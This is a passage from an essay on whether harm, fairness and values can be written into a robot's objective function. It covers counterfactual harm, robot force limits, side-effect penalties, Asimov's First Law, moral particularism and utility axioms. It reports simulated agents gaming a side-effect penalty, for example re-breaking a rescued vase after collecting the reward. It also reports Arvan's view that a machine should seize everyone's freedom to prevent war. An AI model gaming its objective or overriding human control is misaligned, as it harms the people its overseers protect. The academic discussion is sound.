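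By this definition, the car harmed Bob if the default is that he goes uninjured. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been even worse. The manufacturer can then admit that the car harmed Bob but say the harm was justified. Bob can reply that the manufacturer left out the option of an alert, and that compared with that option the harm was strict. The definition shows that they disagree about which options to consider, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, and Beckers and colleagues claim no more than this for it.

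They object that under the rival formula a default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. The doctor has harmed her, yet following the guidelines seems the obvious default. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should instead be no treatment when the question is whether the drug itself did harm.

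They also offer a counterexample to the causal definition. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. An enemy marksman shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a second marksman would have shot the soldier instead. The causal definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second marksman never fired. The officer then counts as having harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

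Two more of their cases cast doubt on whether any single formula can capture harm. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Both cases have the same causal structure, in which one bad act prevents a worse one, but most people think Alice harmed Bob and did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get both answers by counting only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shot. They leave the choice of which effect to count to whoever asks the question, so a robot's designer would have to make it.

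### Who would have been worse off

In a trial of either treatment 1 or treatment 2, 80% of treated and 50% of untreated patients would recover. These figures are compatible with harm to anywhere between 0% and 20% of patients, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. To tell the treatments apart, doctors need to know how each one works.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, conclude that counterfactual reasoning is never strictly necessary for detecting harm. Replying to Mueller and Pearl, who defend such reasoning, they argue that an ordinary analysis gives the same result if it uses the same information. They have a point. A hospital that knows treatment 2 can poison people could record poisoning as a separate outcome and penalize it. But it would then also penalize the deaths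 of ten patients in every hundred who are poisoned by the treatment but would have died of the disease anyway. Whether the treatment harmed those ten is the same question as whether the drone harmed the refugees.

Averages can also hide harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate as the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average. Suppose a new routine in a care home makes six residents better off by 3 points and four worse off by 2. The average rises by 1 point, but the harm rate is 40%.

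Counting the people harmed creates a separate problem when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst (1) to best (6).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
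| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose a hospital switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose. It switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak antibiotics, because at least half of the patients gain each time. But weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of the patients worse off than no treatment would.

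The cycle arises because the rule doesn't account for the size of each gain or loss and changes its baseline at every step. Richens and colleagues weigh harm by size and compare every option with one default, which gives each option a single score and rules out cycles. But if the ranks serve as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5, so under their formula any penalty for harm makes the robot recommend whichever treatment is the default.

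Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which also avoids cycles. This method ranks the two treatments with 80% recovery as equally good. It also needs exact utilities, because two sets of utilities that put the six outcomes in the same order can favor different options. If the outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, strong antibiotics come first. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, giving no treatment comes first.

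### How hard a robot may press

Working robots mostly use simpler proxies for harm. A collaborative robot shares a workspace with people, usually without a fence, so it will sometimes touch them. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists limits on contact force and pressure for 29 places on the body. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's requirements for collaborative robots. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports that the second part of the standard now contains limit values and distinguishes a trapped hand from an arm that the robot pushes aside.

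*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that under the limits in ISO/TS 15066, an unintended contact must not go beyond the point where pain begins. To find that point, researchers working for DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, three times at each place, with steadily increasing force. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that the median threshold was 15 newtons at the jaw muscle and 58 newtons at the tip of the index finger. At the jaw, one person in ten felt pain at 9 newtons or less, and one in ten felt none until the force reached 26 newtons or more. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to decide how many people may still feel pain below it.

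That study supplied only some of the limits. The limits for impacts and blunt contact came from a survey of older literature, and *A Statistical Model* calls them preliminary. The paper describes new tests on 112 people, which included blows from a pendulum. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage nerves that control essential functions, so researchers can't measure a pain threshold at one of the places where an impact would be most dangerous. Men and women had different thresholds in some parts of the body, so a limit for a mixed workforce depends on who is in it.

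A force limit is a good proxy for avoiding harm within its range. It would have stopped the simulated care robot that pressed far too hard on a patient's arm. But DGUV warns that its results can't readily be applied to sick people, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of the standard, does not cover healthcare.

Force sensors also miss many harms. Hutler and colleagues give the example of a floor-cleaning robot that knocks away an old person's cane. The person may fall and be seriously injured even if the robot never touches them. Hutler and colleagues want robots to work from a "harm ontology", a structured list of harms and of what makes particular people vulnerable to them. Besides physical injury, their list includes financial, emotional and reputational harm, and harm to dignity. A robot that reads out a resident's diagnosis in the dining room applies no force, so a pressure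 limit would not prevent it, though a language model might recognize it as harmful.

### Penalties for side effects

Instead of listing harms, a designer can penalize the robot for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta \, d(s, s')$$

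Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. The robot should go around a vase in its way but still break eggs when someone asks for an omelette. Suppose breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 2, the shortcut through the vase earns 1 point, and the omelette earns 10. Any β between 0.5 and 5 then gives the right behavior. But if opening a packet of bandages also counts as a deviation of 2 and earns only 1 point, the robot leaves the packet closed even if someone wants it opened, because the penalty depends only on how much changes.

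The choice of baseline matters here too. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a belt toward a hungry customer. The penalty was meant to prevent damage, but when the baseline was the starting state, two of the three measures of deviation they tried made the robot take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, because eating it would be an irreversible change.

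They then used the state that would have resulted if the robot had never acted. This solved the sushi problem but caused another in a second simulation, where the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

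The best results came from comparing each action with a baseline of doing nothing at that moment, and measuring how many states the action put out of reach. This measure distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, whereas measuring only whether the robot can get back to the baseline does not. But doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where letting go of the controls would lead to a crash. If the robot's actions are compared with that crash, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee all over the seats.

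These experiments were proofs of concept in very small environments, and the researchers chose β by checking which value produced the behavior they wanted. A designer whose robot works in a real kitchen would have no score to check β against.

### The First Law and the robots near a hole

Penalties for side effects target what the robot does. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics goes further by forbidding a robot either to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Hutler and colleagues object that this blurs the distinction between not harming people and helping them. They would instead give each robot a "sphere of responsibility". A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall upstairs, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it hears someone fall. Some inaction still counts as causing harm, as when a surgical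 robot leaves a sponge inside a patient.

In 2014 Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested a simple version of Asimov's First Law on small wheeled robots. One robot had to reach a goal while others, standing in for people, moved toward a hole. The robot repeatedly simulated its possible next moves and predicted the consequences of each for itself and the others. If every move left the others equally safe, it headed for its goal. Otherwise it chose the move that was safest for them.

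When only one robot approached the hole, the rule worked and the rescuer intercepted it. When two approached at once, the rescuer saved neither in 14 of 33 trials. In the others it usually saved one, and occasionally both. It failed partly because it kept recalculating which robot to save without giving any weight to its previous choice, so it could start toward one, turn toward the other and reach both too late.

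A programmer could fix the hesitation by making the robot stick to its first choice. But that wouldn't settle whom it should save, because the First Law doesn't cover cases where the robot can protect only one of two people. Harm was also unusually easy to define in the experiment, because falling into the hole was the only thing that could go wrong.

### When people choose the risk

Some people want things that harm them. In Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), the Open Roboethics Initiative, a group that studies public attitudes to robots, reports 325 responses to its questions about two such cases. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself, tells her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. Jack, who is 42 and severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food against his doctor's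 advice.

More than three-quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said someone else's robot never should. Yet respondents were evenly split when asked directly whether ownership should matter. The article doesn't explain how respondents were recruited, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

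The effect of ownership is still hard to fit into a measure of harm. The drink does the same damage to Emma's liver whether she or the hospital owns the robot, so a formula that scores her health would give the same result in both cases. Hutler and colleagues argue that people should not use a robot to escape their own obligations, which may explain part of the difference. On this principle, a hospital's robot would take on a nurse's duties toward Emma, while her own robot would be doing something she is free to do herself.

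Hutler and colleagues also suggest that a robot may not be responsible for harm that a competent adult chooses to risk. To apply this exception to Emma, someone has to judge whether her addiction leaves her competent to choose. Hutler and colleagues doubt that robots should make such judgments about patients, and propose that a robot pass decisions beyond its abilities to a human partner.

Some respondents to the poll proposed compromises. One suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to program the robot together. This would let Emma decide in advance, perhaps while sober, how much weight the robot should give her later requests. But she might still change her mind and want the drink.

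## Whether a moral concept can be fully written down

Every formula so far for justice, happiness or harm has failed in some case. Perhaps nobody has found the right one yet, but several philosophers have argued that no definition could capture a concept like justice. If they are right, the designer of the canteen robot can keep repairing its formula but will never get it completely right.

People often confuse three claims about a moral concept: that no definition exists, that nobody knows one, and that people don't agree on one. For comparison, there is no largest prime number, while the prime in position 10¹⁰⁰ exists but nobody knows what it is. Astronomers know several definitions of a planet but don't all accept the same one. A designer should stop looking for a definition that doesn't exist but might keep looking for one that nobody has found.

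### Cases that nobody foresaw

In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that even ordinary words have what he called open texture. Suppose the animal next door looks and purrs like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Nothing in the way people have used the word "cat" settles whether this is one. Applied to justice, the argument runs:

1. People fix what a word means by applying it to cases they have met, and by writing definitions with such cases in mind.
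2. They can't foresee every case.
3. Some of the cases they didn't foresee will be ones that neither past usage nor the definitions settle.
4. So no definition that only records past usage settles every case.

According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), Waismann was originally attacking the idea that statements about objects reduce to statements about sense experience. A designer attempts a similar reduction when turning "a fair lunch" into readings from a scale and a camera.

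The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. According to Hart, the rule's writers had never considered toy cars, so they had not decided how much quiet to give up for the children's fun. Whoever applies the rule has to decide that, and the dictionary definition of "vehicle" won't help. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that even clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would cover a working military truck that veterans wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.

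A canteen can run into the same problem. Suppose Dev starts taking a drug that suppresses his appetite. His fair share could now mean the amount his body needs or the amount he wants to eat. These amounts used to be about the same, so nobody had to choose between them.

The best reply is that people can simply decide what a concept covers. A city council can define a vehicle as anything with a motor. That definition settles the question of toy cars, but it also bans electric wheelchairs and lets in horse-drawn carts. A robot's formula is always this kind of decision, because it gives a score to every tray the robot can measure. If the designer defined a fair share by what the body needs, the robot will serve Dev a full tray, even though nobody thought about appetite drugs when writing the formula. A designer can therefore write a complete formula despite open texture, but it will give answers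 in cases where nobody has yet worked out what the answer should be.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Only a gap in meaning is open texture, such as when nobody has decided whether a protein drink counts as breakfast. If the robot doesn't know whether Chloe had breakfast at home, it just lacks information.

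According to Margalit's summary in *Open Texture*, the open-texture argument covers empirical terms in general. "Cat" has open texture too, yet people rarely have trouble using the word. The argument supports the conclusion that no complete definition exists, but only for cases nobody foresaw, and only until somebody decides them. It doesn't explain why a formula for fairness fails in ordinary situations, such as a lunch.

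### Disputes that belong to the concept

In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are essentially contested, including art, democracy and social justice. He imagined a championship without points, in which each team has its own style of play and supporters who argue that it plays best. The supporters all use the word "champions" properly, and part of using the word is arguing over which team deserves it.

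Gallie assumes that a word like "just" is used to praise what it describes, and that the quality it praises has several parts. In a canteen, these might be meeting needs, treating people alike and rewarding work. He also assumes that people can reasonably give the parts different weights, and that no neutral standard ranks these weightings. Ana may put need first while Ben puts work first, and each knows that the other disagrees. Anyone who defines such a word with fixed weights therefore takes a side in the dispute rather than only reporting what the word means.

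Even people who accept the same theory disagree about what it requires. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, gives the example of Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as a means. Some philosophers take this to require that people actually consent, others that they could consent, and others that they would rationally agree from an impartial standpoint. If the robot moves Chloe's pudding to Ana's tray without asking, it breaks the principle on the first reading but perhaps not on the others.

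One reply is that Ana and Ben must share some idea of justice, or they would be talking about different things. Rawls described this shared idea, roughly, as the view that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between their competing claims. Rival theories differ over what is arbitrary and proper. So people can write down the part they agree on, but it gives the robot little guidance. It rules out serving Ana more because her name comes first in the alphabet, but doesn't help the robot choose between need and work.

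Gallie gives a good reason to expect that people won't agree on a definition. To show that no correct definition exists, he needs the premise that no weighting is better than the others. The fact that people keep arguing is weak evidence for that premise, since they may also keep arguing when one side is wrong.

### Reasons that change sides

Another argument appeals to how good people make decisions. The philosopher John McDowell wrote in 1979 that one knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". Jonathan Dancy developed this into a more radical view, moral particularism. According to Berker's *Particular Reasons*, its central claim is that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all moral truths.

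The main argument for particularism starts from the premise that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case, no reason in another and a reason against it in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it, but may not be if the remark is also offensive. In the canteen, the fact that Chloe paid for a pudding is a reason to give it to her. If she paid with money stolen from Dev, it is no reason to. If she paid the cook to take the pudding from Dev's tray, it is a reason not to. To show that morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules captures it, the argument also needs the premise that there is no limit to the facts that can change a reason in this way.

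Dancy claims that a fact that counts against an action, such as that it breaks a promise, sometimes stops counting or counts in the action's favor. This differs from one reason outweighing another. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, an essay first published in 2000, describes a person who judges an action wrong because it breaks a promise, then right because it saved a life, then wrong again because many more people died as a result. A weighted sum can reproduce all three judgments. If a broken promise scores −1, a life saved +10 and a life lost −10, the total goes from −1 to 9, and then to −41 if five people died. The broken promise counts against the action in all three judgments.

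Even so, a rule can state the conditions under which a reason counts for or against an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kant may have thought happiness counts in an action's favor only when the action is consistent with his basic moral principle. Programmers routinely write such conditions. The canteen formula could multiply the calories in the stew by 1 for Ana and by −1 for Dev, who is allergic to it. Reasons that change in this way are therefore a problem for the usual weighted sum of simple features, but not for formulas in general.

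So the argument works only if there is no limit to the facts that can make a difference, and this is harder to defend. Berker objects that if no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it is unclear what it means for something to "count in favor" of an action. Dancy can answer that any principles which happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents" and wouldn't explain why actions are right. That matters to a philosopher looking for explanations, but a designer could still use such principles if they gave the right answers.

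A more cautious particularism accepts that some moral principles may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that, on this view, they are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. A robot guided only by its objective function would still need such principles.

### The pattern reply

The essay with the broken promise is by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who argue that moral judgments must follow a pattern. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, sets out their reasoning in numbered steps, which come down to this:

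1. Two situations that are exactly alike in every non-moral fact must also be alike morally. Philosophers call this supervenience.
2. So every complete description of a situation goes with a fixed verdict, and the verdicts form a (possibly endless) list: if the facts are these, the action is right; if they are those, it is wrong.
3. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it correctly to new ones.
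4. They couldn't do this if the list were random.
5. So the list has a pattern.

Particularists generally accept supervenience, which means that if two lunches are the same down to who cooked, who paid and who is hungry, one can't be fair and the other unfair. They could reply that there is a pattern but nobody can put it into words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that if nobody could know the pattern, nobody could know what is right. If people can know it, they can express at least part of it.

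Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, disputes the inference that if people can learn a moral concept, the things it applies to must share a pattern. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognize a penguin as a bird than to recognize a robin as one, which suggests that they compare animals with typical birds rather than check for a feature all birds share. The philosopher John Horty holds that people learn defaults, such as that birds fly, and when to set them aside. McDowell thinks people learn to apply a moral word by coming to share a way of life. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on colorful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese people would see this as filial piety, but an outsider could watch it several times and still not understand why they do.

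These are good objections to the idea that all right actions share one feature. For a designer, though, typical examples and defaults are almost as useful as a shared feature, because a program can measure how similar something is to a robin or apply a default with exceptions. McDowell's account is more of a problem, because if people's reactions determine which actions belong together, a formula would have to predict those reactions.

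Tsu also mentions jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. All jade is one or the other, but Tsu considers this too trivial to count as a pattern. A list of the two minerals would still be enough for a machine that sorts stones, since it would need only two tests. The length of such a list is what matters to a designer.

### How long the pattern is and what it mentions

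The list for justice could be far too long to write. Sukristiono reports Dancy's objection that the principles supervenience provides are so large and detailed that the same one would almost never apply twice. If a lunch could differ in 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether Ana had worked that morning, there would be about 1.07 billion combinations. A canteen serving three meals a day would need around 980,000 years to serve every combination once.

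A pattern would make the list shorter, but the pattern reply doesn't show by how much. Tsu cites an argument by Jay Garfield that a pattern has to be short and clear for people to learn it. Yet nobody has produced a convincing pattern even for the word "game". People may be following a pattern they can't state, much as they notice a mistake in grammar without knowing the rule. People's brains are finite, so the way they apply "fair" must have a finite description. But a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, and a designer couldn't read and check a description that long.

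*First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* reports a related doubt, that moral decisions involve a potentially infinite number of different situations and that no algorithm is sensitive enough to deal with them all. A short rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the rule for addition does, so the doubt is justified only if the situations differ in ways that no manageable rule can cover.

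Even a short pattern might be impossible to measure. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are all physical objects but can take a huge variety of forms. Purpose is not a concept in physics, so physics gives no reason to group them together. Similarly, a short rule about fair lunches might mention theft, favors and insults. A scale and a camera can record that a pudding moved from one tray to another, but not whether the move was a theft, a favor or an insult.

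Concepts outside morality are also hard to write down fully. An online discussion, *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, asks how anyone could define "I have coffee" in terms of the position and properties of atoms. It points out that nobody would try to define a cat by properties of pixels, and programs learn to recognize cats from examples instead. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that if value words can't be matched to descriptions in other terms, the causes are general and not specific to value. This seems right, although people can check whether coffee was delivered much more easily than whether a division was fair.

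The particularists' argument therefore supports the view that nobody knows a definition of justice and that one may be too long to write. It doesn't establish that none exists. The pattern reply makes it more likely that there is a pattern to find, but doesn't show that a designer could write it down or measure it.

### Moore's open question

The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument against defining moral words, in 1903. He was writing about "good", but the argument can be adapted to "just":

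1. If "just" meant "giving everyone equal calories", it would be pointless to ask whether a lunch that gives everyone equal calories is just. It would be like asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor.
2. The question isn't pointless, and someone who understands all the words can still wonder about the answer.
3. So "just" doesn't mean "giving everyone equal calories".
4. The same is true of any other definition in non-moral terms.

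Each repair of the canteen formula left such a question open. When the robot counted calories, one could ask about Dev's allergy. Counting only the calories that each diner could safely eat still left the question of Chloe's missed breakfast.

The usual reply is that two words can differ in meaning but refer to the same thing. In 1700 a person could understand the word "water" and still find it an open question whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, which it is. A definition can also be correct without being obvious, so people may doubt it until they have thought it through. Finally, the argument's last step generalizes from definitions that have failed to every definition anyone might propose.

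A designer could also reply that a formula only has to rank lunches correctly to close the specification gap, even if it doesn't capture what "just" means. Moore's argument doesn't rule out such a formula, but it does show that a designer can't prove a formula correct by appealing to the meaning of the word. Someone has to make a moral judgment about the lunches the formula recommends.

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, applies Moore's point to machines but allows an exception for narrow tasks. For a chess player trying to win, a good move is simply one that makes winning more likely. The same applies to a food robot whose portions dietitians have already fixed by weight. But no rulebook defines success when a limited amount of food must be shared among people with different claims, even in a small canteen.

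### Fixed meanings and flexible ones

If no definition is fully adequate, a designer might give the robot an approximate one and let it use some discretion. Arvan argues that this leads to a dilemma.

Suppose the designer fixes the meaning of every term and, to be safe, defines respect for people as a ban on using physical force against anyone who isn't hurting someone else. The robot then can't pull a person off an unsafe bridge. The designer could add an exception for rescues, but people don't agree on the full list of exceptions, and each new version would fail in some other case.

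One of Arvan's examples is GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that infers rules from ethicists' judgments about simple cases. It agreed with five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions. As Arvan quotes it, GenEth's rule for driving makes one action preferable to another if the first does at least one point better at staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing imminent harm, or if it meets one of two longer conditions. If a child runs into the road while the next lane is empty, swerving does better at preventing a collision and driving on does better at staying in lane, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other.

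Arvan objects that the test questions were easy, such as what to do about a bale of hay in the road. He also points out that a percentage doesn't measure how bad the mistakes are. A machine that agreed with people 99% of the time would still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% were atrocities.

A designer could instead let the machine interpret the terms for itself. In the film *I, Robot*, a supercomputer interprets Asimov's First Law as a duty to protect humanity as a whole, and tries to enslave people for their own good. Forbidding that interpretation would bring back the problem of fixed meanings. Arvan imagines a nuclear war that a machine could prevent only by temporarily taking away everyone's freedom, and thinks the machine should do so. He expects some people to disagree, and argues that nobody can program the right amount of flexibility when people don't agree on what it is. He also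 argues that letting the machine learn meanings from human behavior doesn't solve the problem, because it could learn people's vices too.

The film shows what could go wrong, but not how likely it is. The dilemma is also less severe when a robot can do little damage. If a canteen robot interprets "no celery for Dev" too strictly, Dev misses a dish he could have eaten. If the robot can decide what "a fair share" means, it might choose whichever meaning makes its usual lunch count as fair, but the result is only a bad lunch. A designer can also fix some meanings and leave others open. Arvan's argument shows that people will disagree about which meanings to fix, but not that every such mixture fails.

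### Why disagreement doesn't make all formulas equal

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that disagreement about what justice is doesn't make one formula as good as another. If ethical questions had no right or wrong answers, any choice would be as good as any other, and struggling over them would make no sense. People do struggle, which suggests that they think some answers are better. They may be wrong, but anyone who says that a formula treats people unfairly has already assumed that some answers are better.

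Agreement doesn't establish what is ethical either. Sparrow points to slavery as evidence that most people can be wrong. *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes widely shared values from what would in fact benefit people, and warns against using surveys to decide what is ethical. It also argues that designers needn't wait for philosophers to resolve their disputes, because people with different theories can accept the same basic standards for different reasons.

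The canteen's first lunch, for example, was stew for two diners and broth for the other two, and its second was a half-and-half mixture for everyone. Both contain 1,800 kcal, so a formula that maximizes total calories ranks them equally. Equality, maximin, both versions of priority and the Nash product all favor the mixture when applied to calories. Of the formulas compared earlier, only a count of the people below some minimum can favor the first lunch, and only if the minimum is more than anyone gets from the mixture but no more than Ana and Ben get from the stew. The robot that weighs trays also ranks the first lunch higher. People who disagree about whether justice requires distribution by need or equal shares can still agree that the robot should stop dividing lunch by weight.

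## Whether values fit on a single scale

People can agree that one lunch is fairer than another without defining fairness. An objective function needs more than a few such judgments, because it gives every option a number, which makes each option better than, worse than or equal to any other. It can therefore match people's values only if those values also compare every pair of options.

### Four conditions for a utility function

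In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences must be like for numbers to represent them. Their answer covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, which matters because a robot rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the four conditions, or axioms, partly with fruit and chocolate. Applied to Ana's dessert, they are:

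- Completeness: of any two options, Ana prefers one or likes them equally. She can't have no view.
- Transitivity: if she likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, she likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
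- Continuity: if she ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.

There is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as Ana does if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions. Continuity provides a way to find the numbers. If the apple is assigned 1 and the chocolate 0, and Ana likes a banana exactly as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana gets 0.7. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 30 for the apple, 24 for the banana and 10 for the chocolate would work equally well. The differences between these numbers are meaningful, unlike those between answers to a happiness questionnaire, but the numbers measure what Ana would risk for a banana, not how much she enjoys it.

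Independence can conflict with the case for giving out the last pudding by lottery. If giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, then independence implies that a coin toss is no better than handing it to Ana, because the toss only mixes two equally good outcomes. A designer can reply that "Ana wins the pudding in a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the robot favors Ana" and should get a higher number.

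This reply works here, but if the designer may always redescribe the outcomes, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) point out in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that any behavior maximizes a function that gives 1 to what actually happens and 0 to everything else. A robot can't use such a function, since nobody can write it down until the robot has acted.

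### Two menus on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that completeness fails even for people who know exactly what they are choosing between. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) presents Chang's argument with two desserts, but it works equally well with two menus, such as stew with apple pie and curry with lemon sorbet. Ana has tasted all four dishes, and all that matters is how much she likes each menu.

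1. Ana finds neither menu better than the other.
2. Whipped cream on the pie would make the stew menu better than it is now.
3. Even with the cream, the stew menu would not be better than the curry menu.
4. If the menus were equally good now, the cream would make the stew menu better than the curry menu, so they are not equally good.
5. So neither menu is better, and they are not equal.

Suppose Ana thinks neither of two menus is better than the other. Adding cream to the stew on one menu improves that menu, but she still doesn't think it is better than the other. No pair of numbers for the original menus can reproduce these judgments. If the numbers differ, one menu is rated better from the start. If both menus get 7 and the cream adds 0.1, the stew menu then scores higher, though Ana doesn't think it is better.

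Chang says that such options are "on a par". They are still comparable, since Ana could easily rank the stew menu above a burnt curry. Laitinen and Sahlgren report Chang's own example in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. It may be impossible to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a very bad composer, so people can compare sculptors with composers.

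Parity is a more specific problem than the lack of a common unit, because people can rank things without one. Goodman notes that nobody can measure the enjoyment of falling in love against that of watching television, yet few people would struggle to choose. *The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and concludes that there are no correct weights for them. But the lack of a common unit rules out a single ranking only if it also leaves some pairs unranked, like the two menus.

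One objection is that Ana does prefer one menu but hasn't worked out which. Chang answers that nobody is better placed than Ana to know what she likes. The British philosopher John Broome instead explains such cases as vagueness. In a line of curry menus running from superb to inedible, the first are clearly better than the stew menu and the last are clearly worse. Somewhere in between, it is indeterminate which is better, just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. On this account there is no fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and the boundary between those three is vague.

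Both accounts fit Ana's answers, but the choice between them matters to an engineer because parity isn't transitive. The stew menu with cream is on a par with the curry menu, which is on a par with the plain stew menu, yet the stew menu with cream is better than the plain one. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that a program would have to learn parity from judgments about pairs of menus, of which a thousand menus make 499,500, since it doesn't follow from facts about each menu alone. They think rival theories that keep transitivity would be much easier to build into robots.

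### What a robot should do with a hard choice

Laitinen and Sahlgren do not expect such a choice to paralyze a robot, because the options are comparable in principle. In Chang's own solution, the person choosing commits to one option and so creates a new reason for it, as a promise does. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that a robot can do this, because it has no authority to create such reasons. Its designer could program it always to serve the curry menu, but the same difficulty can return when the cook improves the stew. They suggest looking more closely at a simpler solution, in which the robot treats both options as good enough and tosses a coin.

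Goodman draws a stronger conclusion, that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. This seems too strong for choosing lunch, where nobody would object to a coin toss. It is more convincing for another of his examples, choosing a definition of fairness for a hiring program, because applicants can reasonably want to know who made that choice and why.

Tossing a coin between options that are on a par can leave a robot worse off. A robot that has planned the stew menu with cream might swap it for the curry menu, which is on a par with it, and then swap the curry for the plain stew menu, which is on a par with the curry but worse than the stew with cream. It can avoid this by remembering which menus it has turned down.

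If a robot with an ordinary utility function scores two menus at 7, adding a spoonful of cream to the stew makes it serve stew every day, even though Ana, the person it cooks for, doesn't think the cream settles which menu is better. Training a robot on people's choices can produce this false precision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare options for AI training generally have to pick one and can't answer that the two are incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that when people have no preference between the options, their forced choice can't reveal one.

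### Populations that no ranking gets right

A ranking can also fail because people want it to meet conditions that contradict one another. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies several such results from ethics to machines. The simplest comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and concerns populations of different sizes. It has four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal:

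- Quality: at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
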